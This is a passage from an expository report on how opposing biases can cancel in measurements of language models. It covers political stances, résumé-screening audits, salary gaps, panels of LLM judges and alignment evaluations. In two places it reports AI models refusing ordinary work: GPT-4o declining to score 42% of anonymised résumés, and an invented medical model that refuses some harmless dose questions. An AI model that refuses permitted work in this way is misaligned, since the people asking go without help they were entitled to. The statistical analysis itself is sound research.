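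They counted a model as having a stance on an issue if at least half of its replies fell into the same category. Under this rule, an even mix of strongly favourable and strongly unfavourable replies does not count as neutral, even though its average would be.

| GPT-4o-mini's majority stance | Issues |
|---|---|
| Entirely or mostly in favour | 67 |
| Neutral or ambivalent | 69 |
| Entirely or mostly against | 44 |
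| No majority for any category | 32 |

The model took a side on 111 of the 212 issues. Counting support as +1, opposition as −1, and neutrality or the lack of a majority stance as 0 would give an average of only +0.11. But this average would reveal little about the model's politics, because supporting something is not necessarily left-wing. On the 20 issues on which Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American voters, every model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans. This agrees with the survey results of Aldahoul and colleagues and is further evidence against offsetting as the general rule.

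### Where to put zero

Of the 212 issues, 25 concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and fascism. Röttger and colleagues note that people may well want a model to consistently oppose these. A score that rewarded neutrality on every issue would penalise a model for condemning them.

Contested political issues have no natural neutral point like the zero in a hiring experiment, where employers contact men and women equally often. For this reason, Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias" and instead describe patterns of expressed positions. On their scale, the midpoint between strong Democrats and strong Republicans is 0.5, while the median voter is near 0.3. Claude 4.5 Haiku's average of 0.32 is neutral relative to the median voter but left of centre relative to the midpoint. The median voter's position also varies by issue, from 0.14 on climate to 0.44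 on immigration, and would be different in another country or decade.

Whether biases cancel also depends on which position is scored as zero. Phi's opposite positions balance almost exactly when zero is the median voter, but they average 0.22 to the left when zero is the midpoint between the parties. Testers can avoid choosing a midpoint by comparing a model's replies to matching requests from the two sides, as some AI companies do when they test for political even-handedness, but they then have to decide which requests match.

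## Opposing causal paths and realistic prompts in AI résumé screening

The hiring experiments in earlier sections changed only the name on a résumé. Real applicants of different races or genders also differ, on average, in education, work experience and where they live. A language model that screens résumés may respond to all of these differences, and their effects on its scores can run in opposite directions and cancel out. The model can also treat matched applicants alike in a simple test but favour one group when the prompt describes a real employer.

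### Three paths from race to a score

The total effect of race on a screening score is the difference between the average score if every applicant were White and the average if every applicant were non-White, with names, education and everything else that goes with race changing too. Researchers who study causation split this total into paths. One path runs through qualifications, such as education, and another through proxies, which are details such as a surname or an address that hint at an applicant's race but reveal little about how well they would do the job. The direct effect is whatever remains.

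Under US employment law, an employer whose hiring process disadvantages one group can defend it by showing that the disparity comes from job-related requirements. That defence fails if the disparity comes from proxies.

In slightly simplified notation, let $S(r, q, p)$ be the average score of applicants of race $r$ who have the qualifications typical of race $q$ and the proxies typical of race $p$, with 1 for White and 0 for non-White. Then

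$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= S(1,1,1) - S(0,0,0) \\
\text{direct} &= S(1,0,0) - S(0,0,0) \\
\text{qualifications} &= \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(1,1,0) - S(1,0,0) + S(1,1,1) - S(1,0,1)\big] \\
\text{proxies} &= \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(1,0,1) - S(1,0,0) + S(1,1,1) - S(1,1,0)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The last two lines each average two comparisons because a model might, for example, give more credit for experience when the surname sounds White. With this averaging, the three effects add up exactly to the total.

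### PopResume

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) used this method to audit language models. They generated 60,884 résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They based the résumés on US population surveys so that education, experience and home state varied with race and gender roughly as they do among real workers. Four text models and four vision-language models, which read images of the résumés, scored applicants' suitability for the job from 0 to 100. Some images included a synthetic photo of the applicant.

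For accountants and auditors, race had a total effect of 0.124 points on GPT-4o-mini's scores, in favour of White applicants. The 95% interval runs from −0.061 to 0.293, so someone who checked only the total would find no significant difference. But the effect through qualifications was +1.217 and the effect through proxies was −1.117, and both intervals are far from zero. The direct effect was only 0.024. White applicants had education and experience that the model scored more highly, but their surnames and home states lowered their scores by almost as much. Gender had similarly offsetting effects on the model's scores for software developers.

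| GPT-4o-mini's scores (points out of 100) | Direct | Qualifications | Proxies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, accountants (+ favours White applicants) | +0.02 | +1.22 | −1.12 | +0.12 |
| Gender, software developers (+ favours men) | −0.88 | +1.63 | −0.78 | −0.03 |

The balance between the opposing effects depends on the applicants as well as the model. If White and non-White accountants differed half as much in education and experience, and the model's response shrank in proportion, the qualifications effect would be about +0.6 and the total about −0.5. The same model could therefore produce a racial gap for an employer with a different applicant pool.

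Yu and colleagues ran 120 evaluations, covering each combination of occupation, résumé format, attribute (race or gender) and model. They describe five patterns, and one evaluation can fit several of them.

| Pattern | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Direct effect although the résumé does not state race or gender | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects in opposite directions, with a total near zero | 6 of 120 |
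| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

Effects cancelled more often than the six evaluations in the second row suggest. That row compares the direct effect with the two indirect effects combined, so it leaves out the accountants, whose two indirect effects cancelled each other. Of all 120 evaluations, 21 had no significant total effect. In 13 of those, the total concealed significant effects in opposite directions along different paths. Six of the other eight came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reading résumé images without photos, and its estimates were mostly too noisy to interpret. For nurses, for example, the interval for the direct effect of gender ran from −3.7 to +2.1 points. The remaining 99 evaluations had a significant total effect, so an audit of totals would usually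 have found an effect, but not which path it came from.

### Direct effects that should not exist

The 49 direct effects in the first row are puzzling. If résumés do not mention race, two applicants with the same name, state, education and experience have essentially the same résumé, so a model cannot treat them differently because of race. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models infer race or gender from details such as names and then use that inference. This is plausible, but by their own definitions an effect that passes through a name is a proxy effect rather than a direct one.

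The way they grouped the data is a more likely source. To get stable estimates, they sorted first names by how typical they are of each gender and age group, surnames into four racial categories, states into four regions and education into three levels. If a model responds to differences within a group, such as differences between Southern states, the analysis cannot assign that response to the right path, and some of it may show up as a direct effect.

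Because the three effects must add up to the total, an error in one path creates an opposite error in another. Mistral-7B's scores for construction labourers had a direct gender effect of −2.429 and a proxy effect of +2.428. Yu and colleagues count this as discrimination masked by cancellation. But if the true direct effect is zero, as it should be for a résumé that does not state gender, the proxy effect is about zero too, and there was nothing to mask. The intervals for both effects exclude zero, but they account only for sampling error, not for errors from grouping. Artificial DIF in exams has a similar cause, because the parts there must also add up to a fixed total.

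For résumés without photos, a safer approach is to add the direct and proxy effects and compare the sum with the qualifications effect. For GPT-4o-mini, the sum is −1.09 for accountants and −1.66 for software developers, while the qualifications effects are +1.22 and +1.63. The effects still nearly cancel in both occupations, although some of the negative effect could come from differences in education that the three levels do not capture.

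### What counts as a qualification

Yu and colleagues treat education and years of experience as qualifications, and name and home state as proxies, but acknowledge that other choices are possible. Moving a variable from one category to the other leaves the total unchanged but can change the conclusion about bias, much as the conclusion about Berkeley depended on whether to compare applicants within departments.

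Home state is the most doubtful of the proxies. An employer might have a good reason to prefer a nearby applicant, and then part of the −1.12 for accountants would be legitimate. The study does not separate the effect of state from the effect of surname, so the size of that part is unclear. Education is a doubtful qualification for some jobs. Among construction labourers, the qualifications path raised women's scores from GPT-4o-mini by about 0.6 points relative to men's. If that increase came from degrees, an employer would struggle to show that the job requires one. Years of experience can also reflect earlier discrimination, in which case a model that gives higher scores for experience perpetuates that discrimination.

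The design also limits what the proxy path can reveal about race. The researchers drew first names according to gender and age only, so race could influence only the surname and the state. The result therefore does not measure the effect of distinctively Black first names, which the experiment with 108 employers used. "Non-White" combines Black and Asian applicants, so a model that favoured one group and penalised the other could appear neutral. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested whether their method recovers a bias deliberately planted in a model, which they suggest as future work.

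Adding photos produced the largest change in the study. When the vision-language model InternVL2-8B scored construction labourers from résumé images without photos, men had an advantage of 0.07 points. With photos, their advantage was 7.16 points, nearly all of it through the direct path. Splitting the first result into causal paths could not have predicted the second, because the bias depended on the photos, which the first test left out.

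### Adding an employer to the prompt

A few paragraphs about the employer can have a similar effect. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models 111 real information technology résumés and varied the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. The models answered "yes" or "no" on whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fairness in hiring.

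The prompt in the plain test contained little else. The realistic prompt also named Meta as the employer, listed job locations and quoted the company's careers page on its culture. The table averages the published results over the four instructions. A positive gap is in favour of Black or female candidates.

| Gap in interview rates (points) | Race, plain | Race, with Meta's details | Gender, plain | Gender, with Meta's details |
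|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | +1.9 | +11.6 | −0.3 | +6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | +10.3 | +0.9 | +2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +1.1 | +8.9 | +1.1 | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.5 | +8.4 | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o | +1.1 | +6.6 | +3.8 | +6.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.5 | +3.8 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | +0.5 | +2.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 |

Apart from GPT-4o's preference for women, the models were close to neutral in the plain test. With Meta's details added to the prompt, all seven favoured Black candidates under all four instructions, by an average of 7.4 points. The plain test missed these gaps because it left out the conditions in which they appear, not because opposing biases cancelled out, since the gaps all run in the same direction.

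Those conditions are hard to predict. When Gemini had to give a brief reason before answering, its racial gap with Meta's details fell to 0.2 points. When the prompt also told it to accept only about the top 10% of candidates, the gap rose to 7.2 points. Karvonen and Marks report that asking for reasons removed the measurable bias, but in their raw data GPT-4o still had a 3.8-point gap, which was in the same direction under all four instructions.

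The models may also have looked neutral in the plain test because they accepted most candidates. A name can change the answer only for a borderline candidate, and a model that interviews nearly everyone has few of those. Mistral interviewed about 87% of candidates in the plain test and 40% with Meta's details. Comparing odds partly adjusts for this difference. The odds of an interview were about 1.2 times as high with a Black name as with a White one in the plain test, and 1.6 times as high with Meta's details. So a shortage of borderline candidates probably explains only part of the change. It does not explain Gemma-3 12B's results, because that model slightly favoured White candidates in the plain test.

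Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity language that came from Meta's careers page, suspecting it caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Biases in the same direction also appeared with details from General Motors and Palantir. The models' stated reasons did not reveal the cause either. Claude Sonnet 4 made different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either one. It described one résumé as "interview-worthy" under a Black woman's name and rejected the identical résumé under a White man's name, partly because of its "outdated" format.

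Removing names did not solve the problem. When anonymous résumés mentioned an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly White one of similar standing, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. A college affiliation can signal more than race, but PopResume's method is meant to isolate this kind of proxy.

### Editing the model's internal representations

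Since instructions against bias had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Using a separate set of synthetic examples, the researchers computed the average activation for texts about White people and for texts about Black people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction $u$ that tracks race. They also found the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along that direction. While the model reads a résumé, they replace every activation $v$ with

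$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u.$$

Here $v \cdot u$ is the activation's position along the race direction. Because $u$ has length one, the new position is $b$ whatever the candidate's name. The rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers did the same for gender, in every layer of the model.

When the prompt included Meta's details, the edit reduced Gemma-3 12B's average racial gap from 10.3 points to 0.2. Mistral's gap went from 11.6 points in favour of Black candidates to 0.6 points in favour of White candidates. The edit also worked on college affiliations, although the researchers had derived the directions from other material. Across all the tests, the remaining gaps averaged less than 2.5 points.

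However, those averages combine the four instructions, and the gaps under different instructions do have opposite signs. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 0.7 points on average, but it favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. Part of this difference could be chance. Each instruction's gap is based on 222 pairs of answers, and if a tenth of the answers changed with the candidate's gender, the standard error would be about 2 points. Still, the averages alone do not show that the edit worked under every instruction.

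The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 to 3.7 points, with the largest drop for Gemma-3 12B. Before the edit, that model selected 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates for interviews. Afterwards, it selected about 67% of both. Removing a racial preference would not by itself raise both rates, so the edit must have made the model more likely to select candidates in general. Such an edit also requires access to a model's internals, so companies that use models such as GPT-4o through an interface cannot make it.

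### Hired more often, paid less

Later studies also found that instructions do little to reduce a preference for women. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and had five models score them in Japanese. On a scale from 1 to 10, candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher than identical candidates with male names. Telling the models to ignore name and gender changed this gap by only about 0.02 points, which was not significant. Removing the names almost eliminated the gap, because the male and female versions were then identical, but GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés without names. Gao and colleagues found that models favouring Black names also tended to favour female names.

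Language models can favor women in hiring but still offer them lower salaries. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models on 120 résumés, asking separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what salary to offer. Across all models, women were 14% more likely than otherwise identical men to get the job, and nearly all the models rated them as more qualified. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average. The overall pay gap was small, at under 3 cents per dollar, though it reached 11 cents for one model in consulting.

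Combining these results into one score would hide the pay gap. Multiplying the chance of being hired by the salary gives women an expected salary per application about 11% higher than men's (1.145 × 0.97 = 1.11). But a woman the employer would have hired anyway gains nothing from the higher hiring rate and still gets the lower offer.

Gerszberg and colleagues also concluded that no fairness instruction helped consistently, but their measure is poorly suited to testing this. They average one minus the p-value across comparisons between genders, assuming that an unbiased model would have a p-value of 1. But when two groups do not differ, p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so an unbiased model's score would vary by chance from one instruction to the next.

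*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pay gap on a much larger set of 2,484 résumés. Five models estimated a salary for each candidate, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0 to 2.8% higher for the male versions of the résumés than for the female versions. But the male and female versions also used different descriptions, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women.

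To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues varied names and pronouns independently of descriptions on 300 résumés, using four of the models. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, but male names and pronouns raised it significantly in only four. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, male names and pronouns lowered the estimate by 0.4%, which was not quite significant, while male-coded descriptions raised it by 1.0%. So names and pronouns explain only part of the main result, and for some models perhaps none of it. The researchers did not ask the models whether to hire the candidates, so the study cannot show whether the same models would favour women in hiring while giving men higher estimates.

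*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) also found that the choice of task mattered. Assigning models different personas and testing their general knowledge produced negligible and mostly random differences, but the models' advice on salary negotiation showed pronounced bias.

### Rewritten résumés and small effects

All these gaps need to be compared with a noise floor, which rewritten résumés can supply. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 fictitious candidates with known skill levels and presented each one's résumé in five versions: the original, a wordier one, one in paragraphs instead of bullet points, one in polished AI prose, and one with the layout errors that often arise when software extracts text from a document. An automatic check rejected any version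 that changed the candidate's qualifications. Small open models then scored each résumé separately, and the candidate with the higher score won each comparison.

Rewriting changed the outcome of 28.5 to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B, the model best at identifying stronger candidates, ranked them correctly 78% of the time but still changed 29.6% of its decisions. These figures somewhat overstate how erratic the models are, because a change from a tie to a narrow preference counts as a different outcome, and a fifth of the comparisons were between equally qualified candidates. The changes also have no demographic direction, so they are evidence of instability, not of bias against any group.

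If 30% of answers changed at random whenever the name changed, a gap based on 222 pairs in Karvonen and Marks's results would have a standard error of about 3.7 points. Mistral's racial gap with Meta's details was 13 to 15 points under three of the four instructions, so random changes are a very unlikely explanation. Gemma-2 27B's average gap of 2.1 points could easily be due to chance. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, and the outcome of a contest between two candidates is easier to change than a single yes-or-no decision.

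A test can also be too insensitive to detect a small bias. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open models 620 résumés without names. The résumés differed only in a section on activities and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or none. The models identified the intended background 76% of the time. But most models shortlisted every candidate, and any effect of background shared by the minority groups was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

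That is not strong evidence of neutrality, and Chen and Xiao do not claim it is. They conclude that the outcomes were too imprecise to distinguish small effects from noise. Every résumé met all the job's mandatory requirements, so hardly any candidate was borderline. The bound also applies only to an effect shared across models. The models' rankings of the backgrounds varied unpredictably, which could be noise or could mean that different models favour different groups. The prompts did not include the kind of employer details or hiring limits that brought out the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's study.

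The same résumés produced a very different result when the models had to choose between two candidates. They selected minority candidates only 0.39 times as often as Anglo ones, which would look like severe discrimination in real hiring. However, the models mostly chose whichever candidate came first. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons and the disparity disappeared, so forcing a choice had turned near-indifference into an apparent bias. But allowing ties can hide a slight preference that would matter when an employer has only one interview left to offer.

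## Panels of AI judges whose biases are meant to cancel

Language models also grade other models' answers. The grading model, or judge, receives a question, one or two answers and usually a list of criteria, then returns a score or picks the better answer. Developers use these verdicts to compare models and choose training data because human graders are slow and expensive.

A judge has length bias if it scores an answer higher or lower because the answer is long. The usual measure is the correlation between length and score. But longer answers are sometimes better, in which case an accurate judge would also show a positive correlation. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) avoids this problem by using pairs in which the better answer is known. It takes the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer and subtracts its accuracy when the better answer is shorter.

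Some testers average several AI judges' scores, hoping the judges' biases will cancel. They then have to decide whether a balanced total is good enough, as exam writers do when different questions favour different groups.

### Four judges with opposite biases

*CoEval* used a panel of four judges: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo from OpenAI, and two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B. They graded answers in summarization, question answering, code generation and reasoning, producing 7,978 valid evaluations.

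| | Correlation between length and score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −0.177 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +0.234 |
| Average size for the four judges, ignoring sign | 0.153 |
| Mean score of the panel | +0.010 (95% interval −0.039 to +0.057) |

The individual biases are unlikely to be noise, because with roughly 2,000 evaluations per judge, chance would typically produce correlations of about 0.02. The panel's average shows no statistically significant length bias, so the individual biases do seem to cancel.

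The panel's correlation is not simply the average of the judges' correlations. If judge $j$'s scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma_j$ and a correlation of $r_j$ with length, then the mean score of $k$ judges has a correlation of

$$r_{\text{panel}} = \frac{\sum_j r_j \sigma_j}{k\,\sigma_{\text{panel}}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{panel}}$ is the standard deviation of the mean score. A judge that uses the whole scale therefore counts for more than one that gives nearly every answer the same score. In a panel of only GPT-3.5-turbo and SmolLM2, the biases would cancel only if GPT-3.5-turbo's scores were about 1.3 times as spread out. A new set of grading criteria could change the spread and upset the balance, even with the same judges.

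### When cancellation does no harm

CoEval gives one correlation for all four tasks combined, so the panel could still be biased in individual tasks. The biases have to cancel within each task, not just on average. The table shows how many points a long answer gains over a short one of equal quality in two invented panels, each with two equally weighted judges.

| Points added to a long answer | Coding | Essays | Average |
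|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Judge B | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| **Panel of A and B** | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Judge C | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Judge D | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Panel of C and D** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the same for both panels. But C and D have opposite biases about the same answers, so their biases cancel in both tasks. A's bias appears only in coding and B's only in essays, so their panel marks down long code and marks up long essays. Someone using its scores to choose a coding assistant would get a ranking biased towards terse models, and a developer who trained a model on them would teach it to write short code and long essays.

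*Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real data. The overall correlations between length and score were weak, at 0.15 or less. Within a single category of task, however, longer answers scored better for some of the graded models and worse for others. The paper reasonably takes this as evidence against a uniform preference for length, but the pattern could still reflect preferences that vary with the kind of answer, or real differences in quality.

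Cancellation also depends on averaging the scores. Suppose three judges have length biases of −2, +1 and +1. Their mean bias is zero, but if they vote between two equally good answers, the longer one always wins by two votes to one. Many panels do vote, including the one in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), where three judges vote on pass-or-fail checks. Claude passes 63.5% of the checks, GPT-5.4 53.6% and Gemini 41.7%. If the judges differ only in strictness, the majority verdict is always that of GPT-5.4, the middle judge, and the vote cannot show whether GPT-5.4 is appropriately strict.

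A panel like C and D can therefore be neutral if its members and weights stay fixed and people use only its average score. Each judge's individual score still contains that judge's full bias.

### Replacing or reweighting a judge

Small changes are enough to unbalance the panel of C and D:

| Change | Panel's bias in each task |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Give D twice the weight of C | +0.33 |
| Replace C with an unbiased judge | +0.5 |
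| Replace C with another judge like D | +1 |

When the biases of a panel's judges cancel out, replacing one biased judge with an unbiased one makes the panel more biased, because the remaining biases no longer cancel. The same happens when a test developer drops a biased question from an exam whose biased questions had balanced each other.

CoEval's neutral result comes from a plain average, but the framework can also weight each judge by how well it agrees with the others. This protects against broken judges. When the researchers added six judges that scored at random to a different panel of four, the plain average's correlation with the true scores fell to 0.16, while the weighted average's stayed at 0.25. But judges with opposite length biases disagree about long answers, so weighting by agreement works against cancelling their biases.

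CoEval also recommends keeping only judges that agree. Its two most consistent judges had a reliability of 0.70, which dropped to 0.45 with a third judge and 0.40 with a fourth. If those two were the OpenAI models, which both penalise length, keeping only them would leave nothing to offset the penalty. Weighting judges by agreement can also fail badly. When five judges with the same error joined four good ones, this method gave the five all the weight and reversed the ranking of answers.

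A panel's membership matters for other biases too. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open-weight models judged one another's answers. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. These advantages roughly balance when every competing family has one judge on the panel. A model from a fifth family would have no such judge, and because the average advantage is 6.7 points, it would be at a disadvantage of about 1.7 points on a panel of four. Removing one family's judge from the balanced panel changed the outcome of 2.2 to 13.4% of comparisons.

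### What determines the direction of the bias

CoEval acknowledges that the direction of a judge's length bias could depend on its vendor, its capability or something else. The two judges that penalised length were OpenAI's and also the more capable ones, while the two that rewarded it were small open-weight models. The paper therefore attributes the cancellation to the mix of directions, but it still recommends choosing judges from different vendors as a convenient way to get that mix. If the direction depends on capability, this advice could fail for a panel of strong judges, since all of them might lean the same way.

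Later evidence does not support a simple rule based on vendor or capability. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. Other pairs had the same content with and without markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold text. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other.

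| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Plain average | +0.18 | +0.53 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured padding and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, although Soumik classes both as frontier models. The five judges come from four vendors, yet averaging their scores leaves a length bias of +0.18, not much below the average size of their individual biases, 0.25. The negative scores are also uncertain, because with 50 pairs the standard error could be as high as 0.14, so Claude may have no length bias.

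Other studies found judges leaning in the same direction. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken dialogue, all the AI judges preferred longer responses, and more strongly than human judges did. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges' scores rose with length on every dimension of quality it measured. Neither result controls for quality, so some of the preference may be due to longer responses being better.

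*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), by contrast, found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including frontier models from early 2026. Across 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers, no judge's choices had a correlation above 0.0103 with the difference in length. If that is right, there is hardly any length bias left to cancel. But 18 of the 21 correlations are below 0.005, and sampling error would normally produce larger ones even if the judges were unbiased, so something in the calculation may be suppressing them. The figures also pool all kinds of question, so a single judge's opposite biases on different kinds could cancel.

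### Biases that the judges share

All five of Soumik's judges favoured markdown. GPT-4o had the smallest bias, at +0.10, so no set of positive weights could bring the panel's average below that. Markdown's readability explains only part of this preference. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97% of the time.

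Adding judges does not help much either. Suppose a tester draws $k$ judges at random from a large population whose biases have a mean of $\bar\beta$ and a standard deviation of $\tau$. The expected squared bias of their average is

$$\bar\beta^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{k}.$$

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. If Soumik's five judges were typical, going from one judge to five would reduce the root mean square length bias from about 0.29 to 0.21, but the markdown bias only from 0.59 to 0.54. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested panels of two to five judges and found the same pattern. Average bias fell steadily as panels grew, but the second judge reduced it most and each further judge reduced it less.

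Judges also make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was $\bar\phi = 0.391$. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

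$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

The result cannot exceed $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6, however many judges a tester adds. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges wrongly answered "contradiction", so they had a common bias in one direction, which averaging cannot remove.

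More capable judges may share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91 to 93% accurate on one set of comparisons, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, even though they come from three vendors. Adjusting for how hard the items were for smaller models barely changed the correlations among frontier judges.

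Errors of frontier and small open-weight judges, by contrast, had a correlation of only 0.07. This supports CoEval's practice of mixing strong and weak judges, but mixing them can lower accuracy. Six frontier and five open-weight judges together were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet their majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the frontier judges.

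### Telling shared bias from quality

Judges can agree because an answer is good or because it is long. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two statistically, using only the judges' scores. For continuous scores, it assumes by default that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. That is risky when the answers being compared are about equally good, because a shared bias, such as the strong preference for markdown among most of Soumik's judges, could then influence the scores more than quality does.

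Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. In their simplest model, the judges' scores on an answer are

$$x = uq + vc,$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality, $c$ is an irrelevant feature such as length, and $u$ and $v$ list how strongly each judge responds to them. If quality and length vary independently in the same way, swapping their labels produces exactly the same distribution of scores. Judges who agree about quality and disagree about length are then indistinguishable from judges who agree about length and disagree about quality, however many answers they grade. Exam data have a similar limit, since pupils' answers cannot reveal a bias common to every question.

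To detect bias, Shin and Sala change a feature of the answers, such as formatting, try to keep the quality the same, and have the same judges score both versions. If the quality is unchanged, any consistent change in score is bias. Their method then gives less weight to the scoring patterns that these rewrites affect.

They tested the new method on answers that another model had rewritten with richer formatting or added references. On a ten-point scale, the rewrites moved a plain average of the judges' scores by 0.51 points for formatting and 0.33 for references. The new method reduced these shifts to 0.30 and 0.23. Part of the remaining shift may be noise, because the figures ignore direction, or a response to real changes, because some rewrites also expanded the answer. The method depends on testers choosing the right features to vary, although calibrating on one kind of formatting reduced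 sensitivity to others.

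## Safeguards for alignment evaluations

An alignment evaluation checks whether an AI model behaves as its developers intend, for example by refusing to help with crimes while still answering ordinary questions. Developers often summarise the results as an average, which can look neutral for any of the reasons in the earlier cases. An evaluator who gets a score near zero can usually find out which reason applies, but needs more data than the score required.

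Take an invented model that answers medical questions. An evaluator sends it 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests and wants it to refuse only the harmful ones, so the target refusal rate is 50%. The model refuses exactly 1,000 requests. With 250 requests in each cell, the breakdown looks like this:

| Topic | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 20% | 92% |
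| Drug interactions | 14% | 84% |
| Prescriptions | 8% | 80% |
| Medical tests | 6% | 96% |
| All topics | 12% | 88% |

The model refuses one in five people who ask about a safe dose and helps one in five who want to forge a prescription. If bias is the refusal rate minus the target rate, it is +12 points for harmless requests and −12 for harmful ones, which average to zero.

### A procedure for scores near zero

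1. Before running the test, name the strata and state a tolerance, which is the largest bias that would be acceptable.
2. Report the signed mean with its margin of error, the noise-corrected spread across strata, and the share of strata biased beyond the tolerance in each direction.
3. Test whether the mean lies within the tolerance, not just whether it differs significantly from zero.
4. Recompute the mean with other plausible weights.
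5. Repeat the test under perturbations (changes that should not alter the right answer).
6. Plant a known bias and check that the test detects it.

Most of these safeguards are established statistical practice. Medical researchers name subgroups before a trial, and tolerance tests, noise correction and reweighting all have long histories. Planting a bias follows the laboratory practice of running known positive samples to check that a test works. Counting strata on each side of a tolerance and requiring all six steps before calling a model neutral are proposals, not accepted standards.

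The evaluator needs to name the strata before seeing the results, because a large set of results can be split in hundreds of ways and some splits will show opposite biases by chance. The evaluator can look for other strata afterwards, as long as new data confirm any biases found in them.

### A mean inside the tolerance and strata outside it

The usual significance test checks whether a bias differs from zero. With a small enough sample, it will almost never detect a bias, so "no significant bias" may only mean that the evaluator collected too little data. A tolerance test, which statisticians call an equivalence test, instead requires evidence that the bias is within a set tolerance. At the 5% level, the evaluator may conclude that the mean is acceptable only if its whole 90% confidence interval lies inside that tolerance.

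In the example, the mean has a standard error of 0.7 points, so its 90% interval runs from −1.2 to +1.2. This is within a tolerance of 2 points for the overall refusal rate, so the model passes. With only 200 requests and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −3.7 to +3.7 and the model would fail, even though its refusal rate would still be exactly 50%.

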